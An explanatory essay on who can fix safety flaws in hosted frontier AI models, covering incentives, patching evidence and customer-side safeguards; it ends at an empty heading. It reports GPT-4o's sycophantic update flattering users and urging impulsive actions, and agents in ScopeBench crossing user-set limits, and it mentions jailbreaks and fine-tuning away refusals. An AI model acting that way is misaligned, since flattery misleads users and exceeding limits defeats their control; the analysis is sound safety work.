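# Who controls safety fixes when a few companies own frontier AI models

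## What a safety fix is and who can make one

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A company trains the model by adjusting the weights repeatedly until the answers improve. Whoever holds the file can then run, inspect and change the model, while everyone else can send it text and read its replies.

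This difference becomes important once a model has a flaw, which is a repeatable behaviour of the model or its safeguards that creates a safety risk. Safeguards are the measures in or around a model that should prevent harmful behaviour. A model has a flaw if it explains how to build a weapon whenever a user phrases the request in a certain way, or if it occasionally recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. A safety fix is any change made to remove or reduce a flaw, from adding a filter on one kind of answer to taking the whole model out of service.

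### Weights, hosting and open release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A model's owner is the company that holds its weights and decides on changes to them. A customer is a person or organisation that uses the model or builds a product on it. Most frontier models are hosted, which means that they run on servers the owner controls or authorises, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For example, OpenAI offers its newest models through ChatGPT Work, the coding product Codex and the API (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026).

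Some companies publish their models' weights instead, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own machines and modify it. These models are called open-weight. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes them from Claude and GPT, which customers can get only through an API.

When a customer sends a request to a hosted model, the model computes an answer on the owner's servers, which return only that answer. The customer's computer never holds the weights, so the customer can alter the input and check the output but cannot alter the computation in between. This restriction would exist even if the contract did not include it.

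When a company hosts a model on its own servers, safety benefits because a change to the model can reach every user at once. This can nearly eliminate the delay between a fix being made and users receiving it, which attackers can exploit in software that people install themselves. The page *Open-weight models* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were published but before they shipped to users.

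### Six steps from discovery to verification

Suppose a clinic offers its patients an assistant that answers questions about their medicines. The clinic built the assistant on a hosted frontier model that it does not own. The assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month, and in 1 of every 200 it gives unsafe dosage advice. That makes 40,000 / 200 = 200 bad answers a month, or about 46 for every week that the flaw stays in place. (The clinic is hypothetical and its numbers are round.)

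Fixing a safety flaw takes six steps: someone has to detect the flaw, diagnose its cause, decide what to do, make a change, release it and verify that it worked.

The bad answers are hard to find, even though they total 200. A nurse who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 39% chance of finding at least one bad answer (1 − 0.995^100). For a 95% chance, the nurse needs to read about 600. The owner can look for the same pattern across all its customers, but it may not know which doses are unsafe for this clinic's patients.

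Diagnosis means finding out where the bad answers come from. The clinic's instructions to the assistant could be causing them, or the model could have learned something false in training. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, could also be cutting off answers before the warning at the end. The clinic can test the first explanation by rewriting its instructions and asking the same questions again. The other two are much easier to tell apart with access to the model's internals and the safeguards around it, both of which the owner controls.

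Then somebody has to decide how to handle a trade-off. A change that makes the model more cautious about doses may also make it refuse a pharmacist's ordinary question, and the owner is accountable to both the pharmacist and the clinic.

Changing the model and releasing the change are separate steps because an owner can hold back a finished repair for testing or give it to some customers first. Owners also release whole models in stages. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October.

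Rare failures also make a fix hard to verify. If the repair did nothing, a reviewer who read 600 transcripts would still find every one of them clean about 5% of the time. The reviewer also has to know that the model has changed, and when, but an owner can alter a hosted model without notice. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers about the access they need, and recommend that owners make clear which model a researcher is using and keep versions stable. In 2026 Anthropic planned a safeguard for Claude Fable 5 that would have lowered the model's performance for researchers using it for competing AI development, without alerting them. The company dropped the plan, according to a June newsletter, *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*.

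The table below shows who can carry out each step on a hosted model. In the table, a "researcher" is an outsider who studies the model through ordinary customer access. An "evaluator" is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews its owner's safety claims, usually with the owner's agreement.

| Step | Customer | Researcher | Evaluator | Government | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Yes, in its own conversations | Yes, with test questions | Yes, sometimes before release | Yes, from tests or complaints | Yes, across all customers |
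| Diagnose | In part: can rule out its own instructions | In part, from answers alone | As far as the owner grants access | As far as law or agreement gives access | Yes |
| Decide | Only for its own product | No | No, but can recommend | Can press for a fix, or order one where it has the power | Yes |
| Change | Not the model, only instructions and filters around it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Release | Only for its own product | No | No | No, but may be able to block a release | Yes |
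| Verify | For its own cases | From answers alone | As far as the owner grants access | As far as law or agreement gives access | Yes |

Outsiders can do a lot at the beginning and end of a correction, but very little in the middle. Governments are a partial exception because one with the right powers can force a decision, though the owner's engineers still carry it out.

### Kinds of fix

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, has published an overview of the protective measures they use or study. Its categories concern severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but most of the techniques would also work for a dosage error. Safety fixes fall into seven kinds.

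- Retraining means training the model again, or training its successor, on different data or towards different goals. Only the owner can do it. It can reach the root of a flaw, but it is blunt: the Forum points out that the text which would help someone modify a pathogen also helps people develop vaccines.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, which changes its weights. The owner of the clinic's model could train it on a few thousand correct answers about doses. Some owners let customers fine-tune a version of their own on the owner's servers, and the shared model then stays as it was.
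- Changed standing instructions alter the text that the model receives ahead of every conversation. The owner can rewrite them for its own apps, and a customer can rewrite them for its own product. This is quick and cheap, and the weights stay the same, so the model may still fail to follow what it reads.
- Classifiers block dangerous requests or answers on their way in or out. An owner can put one in front of all its traffic. The Forum notes that classifiers may also suit companies that build on somebody else's model.
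- Rollback puts an older version back into service. It helps if the older version lacks the flaw, and it brings back whatever flaws the owner has repaired since. A customer can roll back only while the owner keeps the older version available.
- Restricted access limits who may use a model, or which of its abilities they may use, for instance by checking users' identities or offering tiers of access. The owner sets these limits, though a customer can set narrower ones inside its own product.
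- Withdrawal takes the model out of service. A customer can stop using a model, but only the owner can withdraw it for everyone. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it removed access to its Fable and Mythos models for all users after the US government intervened, as *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported.

Only retraining and fine-tuning change what the model has learned. Rollback swaps one set of weights for another, and the remaining four leave the flaw in place but are meant to keep it from causing harm. Methods for removing knowledge from a finished model are still experimental, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a small amount of further training may restore what they removed. It reports that developers rely more on measures applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably, and that they usually combine several. So a customer who asks for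 a repair will probably get a filter or a new instruction first, and a change to the weights later, if at all.

### Structured access

Owners have commercial reasons to keep their weights private, but they also have a safety argument. Its best-known statement is *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example of a hosted model. Structured access means setting up "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering the system or building a copy.

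The first part does little without the second. A developer may train a model carefully to refuse dangerous requests, but if it then publishes the weights, any user can train the refusals away. The Frontier Model Forum cites later research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to do this. Publishing most of a system and withholding one piece doesn't help either. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without limits. Shevlane argues that with knowledge of this kind, there is no middle point where people know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones.

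Hosting avoids the difficulty by letting people use the tool without having the file. The owner can also monitor how people use a hosted model, block those who break the rules, and remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a developer that has published its weights cannot recall them. This is a strong reason to leave corrections to the owner when flaws are discovered only after release, as a large share of them must be.

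A restriction that stops users from modifying a model also stops them from repairing it. Training a model to stop refusing requests and training it to give correct drug doses are technically the same operation, performed on the same file with different examples. A clinic that is barred from modifying the model therefore can't correct its dosing errors, however good the clinic's pharmacists are.

Shevlane leaves room for outside changes. A customer could propose a modification, which the owner would vet on safety and ethical grounds and make without giving the customer direct access to the model. A researcher could upload an analysis tool for the owner to run on the model and get back the results. The owner could also give deeper access to researchers it trusts. Outsiders can therefore repair a hosted model, but only if the owner agrees or another body has the authority to make it agree.

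The chapter considers the objection that all this concentrates power in the hands of AI developers who also have a product to sell. One of Shevlane's two replies is that the owner need not have the last word. Governments could set standards for access and require owners to admit outside researchers, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, or an independent body could host many companies' models and decide who may do what with them. This shows that hosting and owner control can be separated, but not that they will be. How well the reply holds for any particular flaw depends on what institution exists when somebody finds it.

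The other reply is that publishing a model's weights lets each user do as they like with their own copy but gives them no power over what others do with theirs. If the clinic had downloaded the model, it could correct its own copy without asking anyone, but every other clinic would go on running the flawed model until it did the same. A single correction to a hosted model can serve all of them, provided that the owner makes it.

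An owner may also fix a flaw in a way that doesn't help the customer who reported it. In one of Shevlane's examples, a developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis leaves the medical text in the training data and refuses access to anyone who wants the model for that purpose. Refusing the clinic access would end the 200 bad answers a month, but it would also end the other 39,800 conversations.

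### How few companies own the frontier

How much this matters depends on how many owners a customer can choose between. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166 each, so these five models came from three companies.

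Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by November the top two models on the index were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, newer models from two of the same companies. Hong tried both on real tasks from Epoch's work, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees, so a top ranking on the index does not guarantee reliable answers.

Open-weight models are the main alternative and are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days, using a different index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points.

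| Model | Weights | Score | Days since a proprietary model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Private | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | Open | 323 | 177 |

The comparison covers only models the public can use. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, in which case the true lag is longer.

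Other measurements give similar lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity skills alone at six to seven months in October. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. If so, the private tests are the better guide for a clinic, because its patients' questions appear in no benchmark.

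Counting companies gives much the same picture as counting points. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, found four substantive providers of closed models in a review of 2025, and far more providers of open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten best models on another Artificial Analysis index as of 1 September. The first four are closed and the next four are open. All of these rankings measure capability, and are a poor guide to how many people use each model.

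A customer unhappy with an owner's response can therefore switch to one of a handful of other owners, or use an open-weight model that is some months behind and take responsibility for all six steps itself. A clinic that switches to another frontier company may get a model without the dosage flaw, but it will still depend on the new owner for the next correction.

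## Why a company's own interest can leave a flaw unfixed

A clinic that depends on a model's owner for fixes needs to know when the owner will want to make them. Owners fix many flaws voluntarily, but they weigh each fix against their own costs and losses, which can differ a good deal from those of everyone the flaw affects. Before frontier models existed, economists studying monopolies, television and software bugs had worked out most of the reasons a company might leave a flaw unfixed.

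### Harm the owner does not bear

Suppose a flaw in a hosted model will cause $10 million of harm, and fixing it would cost the owner $3 million in engineers' time, computing and business lost from users who dislike the change. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) The fix is worth making for society as a whole. But suppose the owner bears only 20% of the harm, through refunds and cancelled subscriptions, while the other 80% falls on patients, customers and people who have never used the model. Leaving the flaw alone then costs the owner $2 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so an owner that considers only its own finances won't fix it.

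The owner gains from a fix when its share of the harm, s, times the total harm, H, is greater than the cost of the fix, C. Its break-even share is therefore C/H, which here is 3/10, or 30%. Society gains whenever H is greater than C. With a 20% share, the owner gains only from fixes that cost less than 2 million dollars, while society gains from any that cost less than 10 million. Fixes that cost between those amounts would benefit society but not the owner.

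Publicity and liability can both increase the owner's loss from a flaw. If press coverage would cost the owner another 1 million dollars in lost customers, its loss rises to 3 million and it breaks even on the fix. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. People other than the owner bear 8 million dollars of the harm, so the owner also breaks even if it expects to pay them back one dollar in every eight. Neither publicity nor liability has to be very strong in this example. Publicity can also lead the owner to spend too much. If a frightening story about a flaw that does 1 million dollars of harm would cost the owner 4 million in business, the owner will spend 3 million to prevent 1 million in harm.

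The same comparison affects how quickly a flaw gets fixed. An owner that intends to fix the clinic's dosage flaw still has to decide how many engineers to take off other work. Each week of delay means about 46 more bad answers, and the owner bears little of the harm they cause.

### The buyer who sets the price

A company may leave a flaw unfixed even when all the harm falls on paying customers, who should be willing to pay more for a safer model. As Spence (1975) explained in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, a monopolist cannot learn from its price what most of its buyers think quality is worth.

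If everyone pays the same price, that price depends on the marginal buyer, the one who is only just willing to pay it. Suppose a model has 100 buyers and a fix costs 300 dollars. The buyers value the fix at 6 dollars each on average, or 600 dollars in total, so it is worth making. But the marginal buyer values it at only 1 dollar. The owner can raise its price by 1 dollar and keep all 100 buyers, which earns it 100 dollars, 200 less than the fix costs. Raising the price further would add almost nothing if the improvement is small, because a monopolist has already set its price at the point where a small further rise loses about as much from departing buyers as it gains from the rest.

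The owner's incentive to make a fix can also be too strong. If 100 buyers valued the fix at 1 dollar on average but the marginal buyer valued it at 6 dollars, the owner would earn 600 dollars from a fix worth 100 dollars to buyers. Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2018) state the general rule in *Quality overprovision in cable television markets*. A monopolist improves quality until the cost of a little more equals its value to the marginal buyer, whereas a planner acting for everyone would use the average value across all buyers.

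Crawford and colleagues then measured which error US cable companies made between 1997 and 2006, using almost 12,000 observations, each covering one cable system in one year. They measured quality by the number of channels in a bundle, giving more weight to channels that cost cable companies more. They used estimates of demand and cost to calculate which bundles would have been best for buyers and sellers together. The real bundles were 23% to 55% higher in quality than those and 33% to 74% more expensive. The reason was satellite television, which offered larger bundles. When the researchers removed the satellite companies from their simulation, the excess essentially disappeared.

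Rivalry can make a company overspend on the kind of quality its rivals offer. In AI, this is more likely to be performance on well-known benchmarks than how often the model gives wrong doses, though that is a guess by analogy. The marginal buyer of a frontier model is probably a light user who could cancel in any month. A clinic that has built a product on the model cares far more about doses, but the model's owner doesn't have to worry about losing the clinic when setting a price.

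This argument assumes a single price, whereas AI companies sell several versions of their models at different prices. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) studies a seller that pays once to develop its best version and can then copy it, or cut it down into cheaper versions, for nothing. When the seller improves the best version, it earns what that version's least keen buyer would pay for the improvement, multiplied by the number of that version's buyers. The seller's incentive to make the improvement therefore still depends on a marginal buyer, the one who is only just willing to buy the best version.

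A simple case shows the size of the shortfall. Suppose buyers' taste for quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each buyer will pay up to taste × quality, and developing quality q costs q²/2, so that each further unit costs q. The average taste is 1/2, so the best quality for society is 1/2. The monopolist earns most by selling only to buyers whose taste is above 1/2. A further unit of quality lets it charge that half of the population 1/2 more, which brings in 1/4. It therefore stops at a quality of 1/4, half of what would be best for society.

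In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, competition makes this shortfall worse, although more buyers get the full version. Price competition lets a company charge only for the quality its rival can't match. The model suits a safety fix to shared weights quite well, because the owner pays for the fix once and can deliver it to everyone. It works less well for a fix that makes every answer more expensive to compute.

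### Flaws buyers cannot see and customers who stay

All of this assumes that buyers notice the improvement. According to *Price Versus Quantity* (Metrick and Zeckhauser, 1996), a producer of better goods sells more of them at a higher price if production costs are constant and buyers know the quality. The clinic can barely measure the quality of the model it already uses, and a customer comparing two models before signing a contract has the same difficulty with both. If no buyer can see the fix, the owner earns nothing from it instead of the 100 dollars.

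A customer who does see a flaw may still stay. To move its assistant to another model, the clinic has to rewrite its instructions, test the answers again and perhaps accept new faults in place of the old one. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, includes such loyal users in a model of web browsers, which are free and so compete on quality. In the model, n companies each choose a level of security s, which costs them φs²/2. A share B of all users never switches browser. The rest divide among the companies in proportion to how secure each browser is, and every user brings in revenue a. In equilibrium each company chooses

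s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

If a/φ is 1 and nobody is loyal, two companies each choose a security level of 0.50, three choose 0.47 and four choose 0.43. If half of all users are loyal, every figure falls by about 29%, since there are fewer users to compete for. Each company provides more security when it has fewer competitors because it has a larger share of the users to win, but a monopolist chooses zero. This last result assumes that everybody needs a browser, whereas the clinic could go back to answering patients by telephone.

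### Racing to release

Competition also affects when a company releases a product. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, point out that developing a patch, a software repair sent out after release, costs the same however many customers receive it. A company therefore has a reason to release early with more bugs and patch later, when it has more customers. In their model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and spends more on patching afterwards.

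Releasing a product now and patching it later can suit a customer who wants it right away and gets the patch in time, but it doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose. The owner of a hosted model is presumably more tempted to do this, because its fixes reach users quickly. Racing also makes a fix more expensive. Part of the 3 million dollars in the opening example could be the cost of delaying the owner's next model, and that cost grows when a rival is close behind.

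### Why an owner may prefer not to write a flaw down

Liability can push an owner to fix a flaw, but it can also make keeping a record of the flaw risky. People who sue over a harmful answer usually have a stronger case if they can prove that the owner knew about the flaw, and an internal report or a message between engineers may prove it. The flaw in the earlier example does 8 million dollars of harm to people other than the owner. Suppose those people have a 5% chance of recovering that money if the owner has no record of the flaw, and a 25% chance if it has one.

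| Millions of dollars | No record | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's own loss if it leaves the flaw | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Damages it expects to pay | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Total cost of leaving the flaw | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Cost of fixing it | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cheaper choice | Leave it | Fix it |

An owner with a written record of the flaw fixes it and pays 3 million dollars. An owner that never investigated, or whose staff discussed the problem only in person, leaves the flaw and expects to lose 2.4 million, so it is 0.6 million better off without the record. Liability strong enough to make an owner repair a flaw it knows about can therefore give it a reason not to find out. The missing record also slows any later repair, because engineers on another team have nothing to look up.

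Courts can weaken this incentive by asking what a careful company would have found, as well as what this one knew. If injured people had a 25% chance of recovering damages whether or not the company had investigated, leaving the flaw would cost the owner 4 million dollars, and it would do better to investigate. US federal courts also do not accept a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, so a company can fix a flaw without strengthening the case against it. That protection does not cover a report that an engineer wrote before anyone was hurt. It is hard to find out how often AI companies avoid writing things down.

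### What pushes an owner towards a repair

A company's size can work in the public's favour. A fix costs about the same however many people use the model, but the harm from a flaw grows with the number of users. If five times as many people used the model in the opening example, the flaw would do 50 million dollars of harm and the owner's 20% would come to 10 million. The break-even share would fall from 30% to 6%. A dominant owner also bears more of the damage when a flaw reduces public trust in AI generally, whereas a small company's competitors can end up bearing most of it.

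A company that sells a chatbot, a coding tool and an API under one name may lose customers of all three if a flaw in one damages its reputation. Only flaws that people hear about can do this, so the risk gives the company the least reason to fix flaws that are hard to see.

Large customers can avoid the problem that Spence described. They negotiate their own contracts, so they can tell the owner what a fix is worth to them and threaten to leave if they don't get it. In the opening example, a hospital group that brings in 1.5 million dollars of profit could get the flaw fixed by itself, because the owner would then stand to lose 3.5 million dollars by doing nothing. If the same flaw affects the small clinic, the clinic also benefits when the owner repairs the shared model, but not when the owner only adds a filter to the hospital group's product.

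Customers are also biased judges. They pay none of the 3 million dollars, so they would ask for the fix even if it cost 30 million and made the model worse for everyone else. Only the owner has to weigh both the expense and the effect on other users, which is a reason to leave the decision with the owner when it also bears most of the harm from the flaw.

People in software have long disputed whether a vendor's dominance helps security on balance. Jo recounts that a group of security experts, including Bruce Schneier, argued in 2003 that a dominant vendor has less reason to provide good security because its market power protects it. As an example on the other side, Jo notes that Microsoft, whose Windows ran on 87% of desktop computers in 2017, released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack two months before the attack.

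### How quickly software companies patch

Software offers better evidence than anecdotes because researchers can often find out when a company learned of a security flaw and when it released a patch. They can then measure, in days, how competition and publicity affect the time between the two.

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared patching times for flaws shared by different numbers of companies. They found that companies responded both to direct rivals with the same flaw and to companies in other markets that had it. An earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated two effects separately. Competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average, because users compare companies that sell similar products and penalise the slow ones. The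 threat of disclosure brought them forward by another 24 days, because a company that patches a shared flaw implicitly reveals it in everyone else's product. Companies with larger sales were also faster, by about 2.5 days for each 10% of additional sales, as one would expect if the harm grows with the number of users and the cost of a patch does not. Jo dates the data to 2000–2003.

Publicity also seems to speed up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compiled data from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, and from the security site SecurityFocus, and found that public disclosure made companies patch sooner. An earlier paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, noted that there was no good evidence that embarrassment led companies to make more secure software, and some anecdotal evidence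 that it did not.

Jo's study of browsers complicates the result on competition. It covers 586 flaws that three research programmes reported to browser companies between 2007 and 2016. The companies took an average of 100 days to patch a flaw after it was reported. They patched about 5 days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor, after controlling for the severity and type of the flaw, the age of the software, the company and the date.

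That advantage weakened or reversed for dominant companies. In one of Jo's two types of regression, having one fewer competitor was associated with a patching time about 7% shorter for most companies, but about 21% longer for a company with at least 40% of the market. The other type showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Only about 76 of the 586 flaws belonged to companies that large, and 441 were in Internet Explorer, so the study may describe Microsoft better than it describes browser companies in general. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same conclusion.

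Jo also finds that companies patched about 50 days sooner when the research programme published the flaw within its usual deadline, which ranged from three to six months. This probably overstates the effect of deadlines. A programme that publishes as soon as a patch is ready will meet its deadline whenever the company patches quickly, whatever the reason, so some of the 50-day difference may reflect fast patching that the deadline didn't cause.

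The findings on competition can be reconciled because the studies count different groups of companies. Arora, Forman and colleagues count companies that have the same flaw, so a customer can see that one has patched it and another has not. Jo counts all companies in the market, including those without the flaw, so customers may have no faster company to compare a slow one with. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a shared flaw is a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that works on several companies' models. If customers could see which companies had fixed it and when, the slowest would probably come under pressure. Adding a sixth company to a market of five might make less difference, and on Jo's evidence could even slow repairs a little.

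The numbers of days should not be applied to AI models. A security patch has a release date, and engineers can usually check that it closes the hole. A fix to a model might reduce bad answers from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, which leaves no clear date on which the flaw was patched. The fix may also make the model less useful to other users, which gives the owner a reason to hesitate that a browser company seldom has. Because Jo's sample contains only flaws that companies eventually patched, it provides no evidence about why an owner would leave one unfixed for good. The effect of publicity is the most likely to apply to AI models, since bad press adds to an owner's losses whatever it sells.

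### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, including for users' mental health.

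OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the standard tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this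 the wrong decision.

| April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was not behaving as expected; changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 | Published a first account |

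OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, with a partial fix within hours of deciding that something was wrong and a complete rollback about two days after that decision. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that widespread user complaints came first, so publicity may well have helped. OpenAI also had an older version ready to restore.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions revenue, and they give no reason to think the company knowingly put profit ahead of safety. The mistake they describe is closer to the problem of hidden quality. A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer at that moment, but not whether the user regrets a decision based on it a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A company that relies on such signals can release a harmful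 update while believing its customers prefer it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to describe even small updates from then on. Users noticed anyway because flattery is visible in almost any conversation, but the clinic's dosage flaw would be much harder to spot.

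## What customers can correct without the owner

A clinic that finds unsafe dosage advice in its assistant can change the model's input, check its output, narrow what the assistant does, or switch to another model, all without waiting for the model's owner to reply. Some of these measures cost much more than others, and the owner can undo several of them by changing or retiring the model.

### Standing instructions

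The clinic would probably start with its standing instructions, which a pharmacist can rewrite in an afternoon. The only running cost is the extra text, which suppliers bill by the token (a word or part of a word).

Recent studies seem to disagree about how well this works. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) added safety instructions to six models working as agents, carrying out tasks through software tools. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained less than half a point, GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3 points, and the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5. *One Battle After Another* (2025) removed such instructions from 50 sample tasks, and the performance of its strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, dropped the most.

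The content of the instructions probably explains the difference. In the second study, the instructions gave the model task requirements it had no other way to learn, whereas general safety advice mostly repeats what a strong model has already learned. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) likewise found no benefit from telling models to follow instructions better. Telling a model to "be careful with doses" will therefore probably achieve little, while telling it to "ask for the patient's age and weight, and quote doses only from the attached leaflet" gives it information it lacks.

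An instruction that works on one model may not work on another. In the same study, one instruction to adopt a persona made the small model Qwen3-8B much less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Owners also withdraw settings and services that customers use alongside instructions. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are, and customers should use instructions instead. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable instructions to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code, which is a safer place for it.

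### A filter on questions and answers

A customer can also put its own filter between the model and its users to check questions, answers or both. Simple filters search for fixed patterns, such as personal data, while others are language models trained to compare a text with a policy. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) also lists filters that use the probability the model gave each word to estimate whether an answer is made up. These work only if the owner's API returns those probabilities.

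Suppose the clinic's filter catches 80% of the 200 bad answers each month and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. It stops 160 bad answers and lets 40 through, but it also blocks 796 of the 39,800 good answers. Because bad answers are so rare, even this low false-alarm rate means that about five out of every six blocked answers were fine.

Published results can look much better. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter called Jev cut the share of 720 harmful prompts that a model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%. Jev scores each prompt and blocks the highest-scoring ones immediately. If a prompt scores in the middle range, Jev lets the model answer and then checks the answer. Jev blocked 698 of the harmful prompts and 24 harmless ones before the model saw them. The model still answered about 17 of the remaining 22 harmful prompts, so the check on answers stopped five at most. A patient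 who receives a wrong dose has usually asked an innocent question, so the clinic would depend almost entirely on that second check.

The clinic therefore needs a filter with some information about medicines. Some filters accept a policy written by the customer, and *SafePyramid* (2026) tested five of them alongside frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard filters did much better when the relevant part of a policy was picked out for them, but they still struggled with policies that defined new concepts. A short list of maximum doses will probably work better for the clinic than a prescribing manual.

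*GuardianAgentBench* compared external guardrails directly with instructions. The guardrails raised the scores of all six models by 2.8 to 7.7 points, more than instructions did for any of them.

A clinic can also keep its filter when the owner retires the model, especially if the filter is downloadable and runs on the clinic's own computers. The filter still needs new tests, because the next model may make different mistakes. It can only add to the owner's safeguards, so customers cannot loosen a classifier that the owner puts in front of the model, such as the stricter one imposed on users of Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

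### Human review and a narrower use

The clinic could send the answers that the filter flags to a pharmacist, who would release the good ones, instead of blocking them all. The filter flags 956 answers a month (160 bad and 796 good), so reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 48 hours a month. The 40 bad answers that the filter misses would still reach patients, and a pharmacist who sees five good answers for every bad one may start approving answers out of habit.

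The clinic could also stop the assistant from answering questions about doses and give patients a telephone number instead. This is easier for software than detecting wrong doses, because it only has to recognise that a question is about doses. Suppose 6,000 of the 40,000 conversations are about doses, these contain all 200 bad answers, and the software recognises 95% of the conversations about doses.

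| Measure | Bad answers left per month | Effect on good answers | Pharmacists' time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | None | None |
| Filter that blocks | 40 | 796 lost | None |
| Filter, with a pharmacist checking what it flags | 40 | 796 delayed | 48 hours |
| Pharmacist checks every answer | 0 at best | 39,800 delayed | 2,000 hours |
| Dose questions go to the telephone | 10 | 5,510 replaced by calls | 285 hours |

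The table is based on reviewers making no mistakes, every redirected patient calling, and each call taking three minutes. The clinic could avoid many of the calls by having the software reply with text a pharmacist has already approved for each medicine.

Instructions alone are a weak way to limit what an assistant is used for. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that none of the models it tested reliably refused requests outside their assigned role, though reminding them of their instructions helped substantially. The risk is greater with agents because they can act. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents authorised hacking tasks in which the only route to the goal crossed a limit the user had set. The agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. If the clinic doesn't want its assistant to change prescriptions, it should give the assistant no access to the prescription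 system, a restriction that holds whichever model the clinic uses.

### Staying on a fixed version

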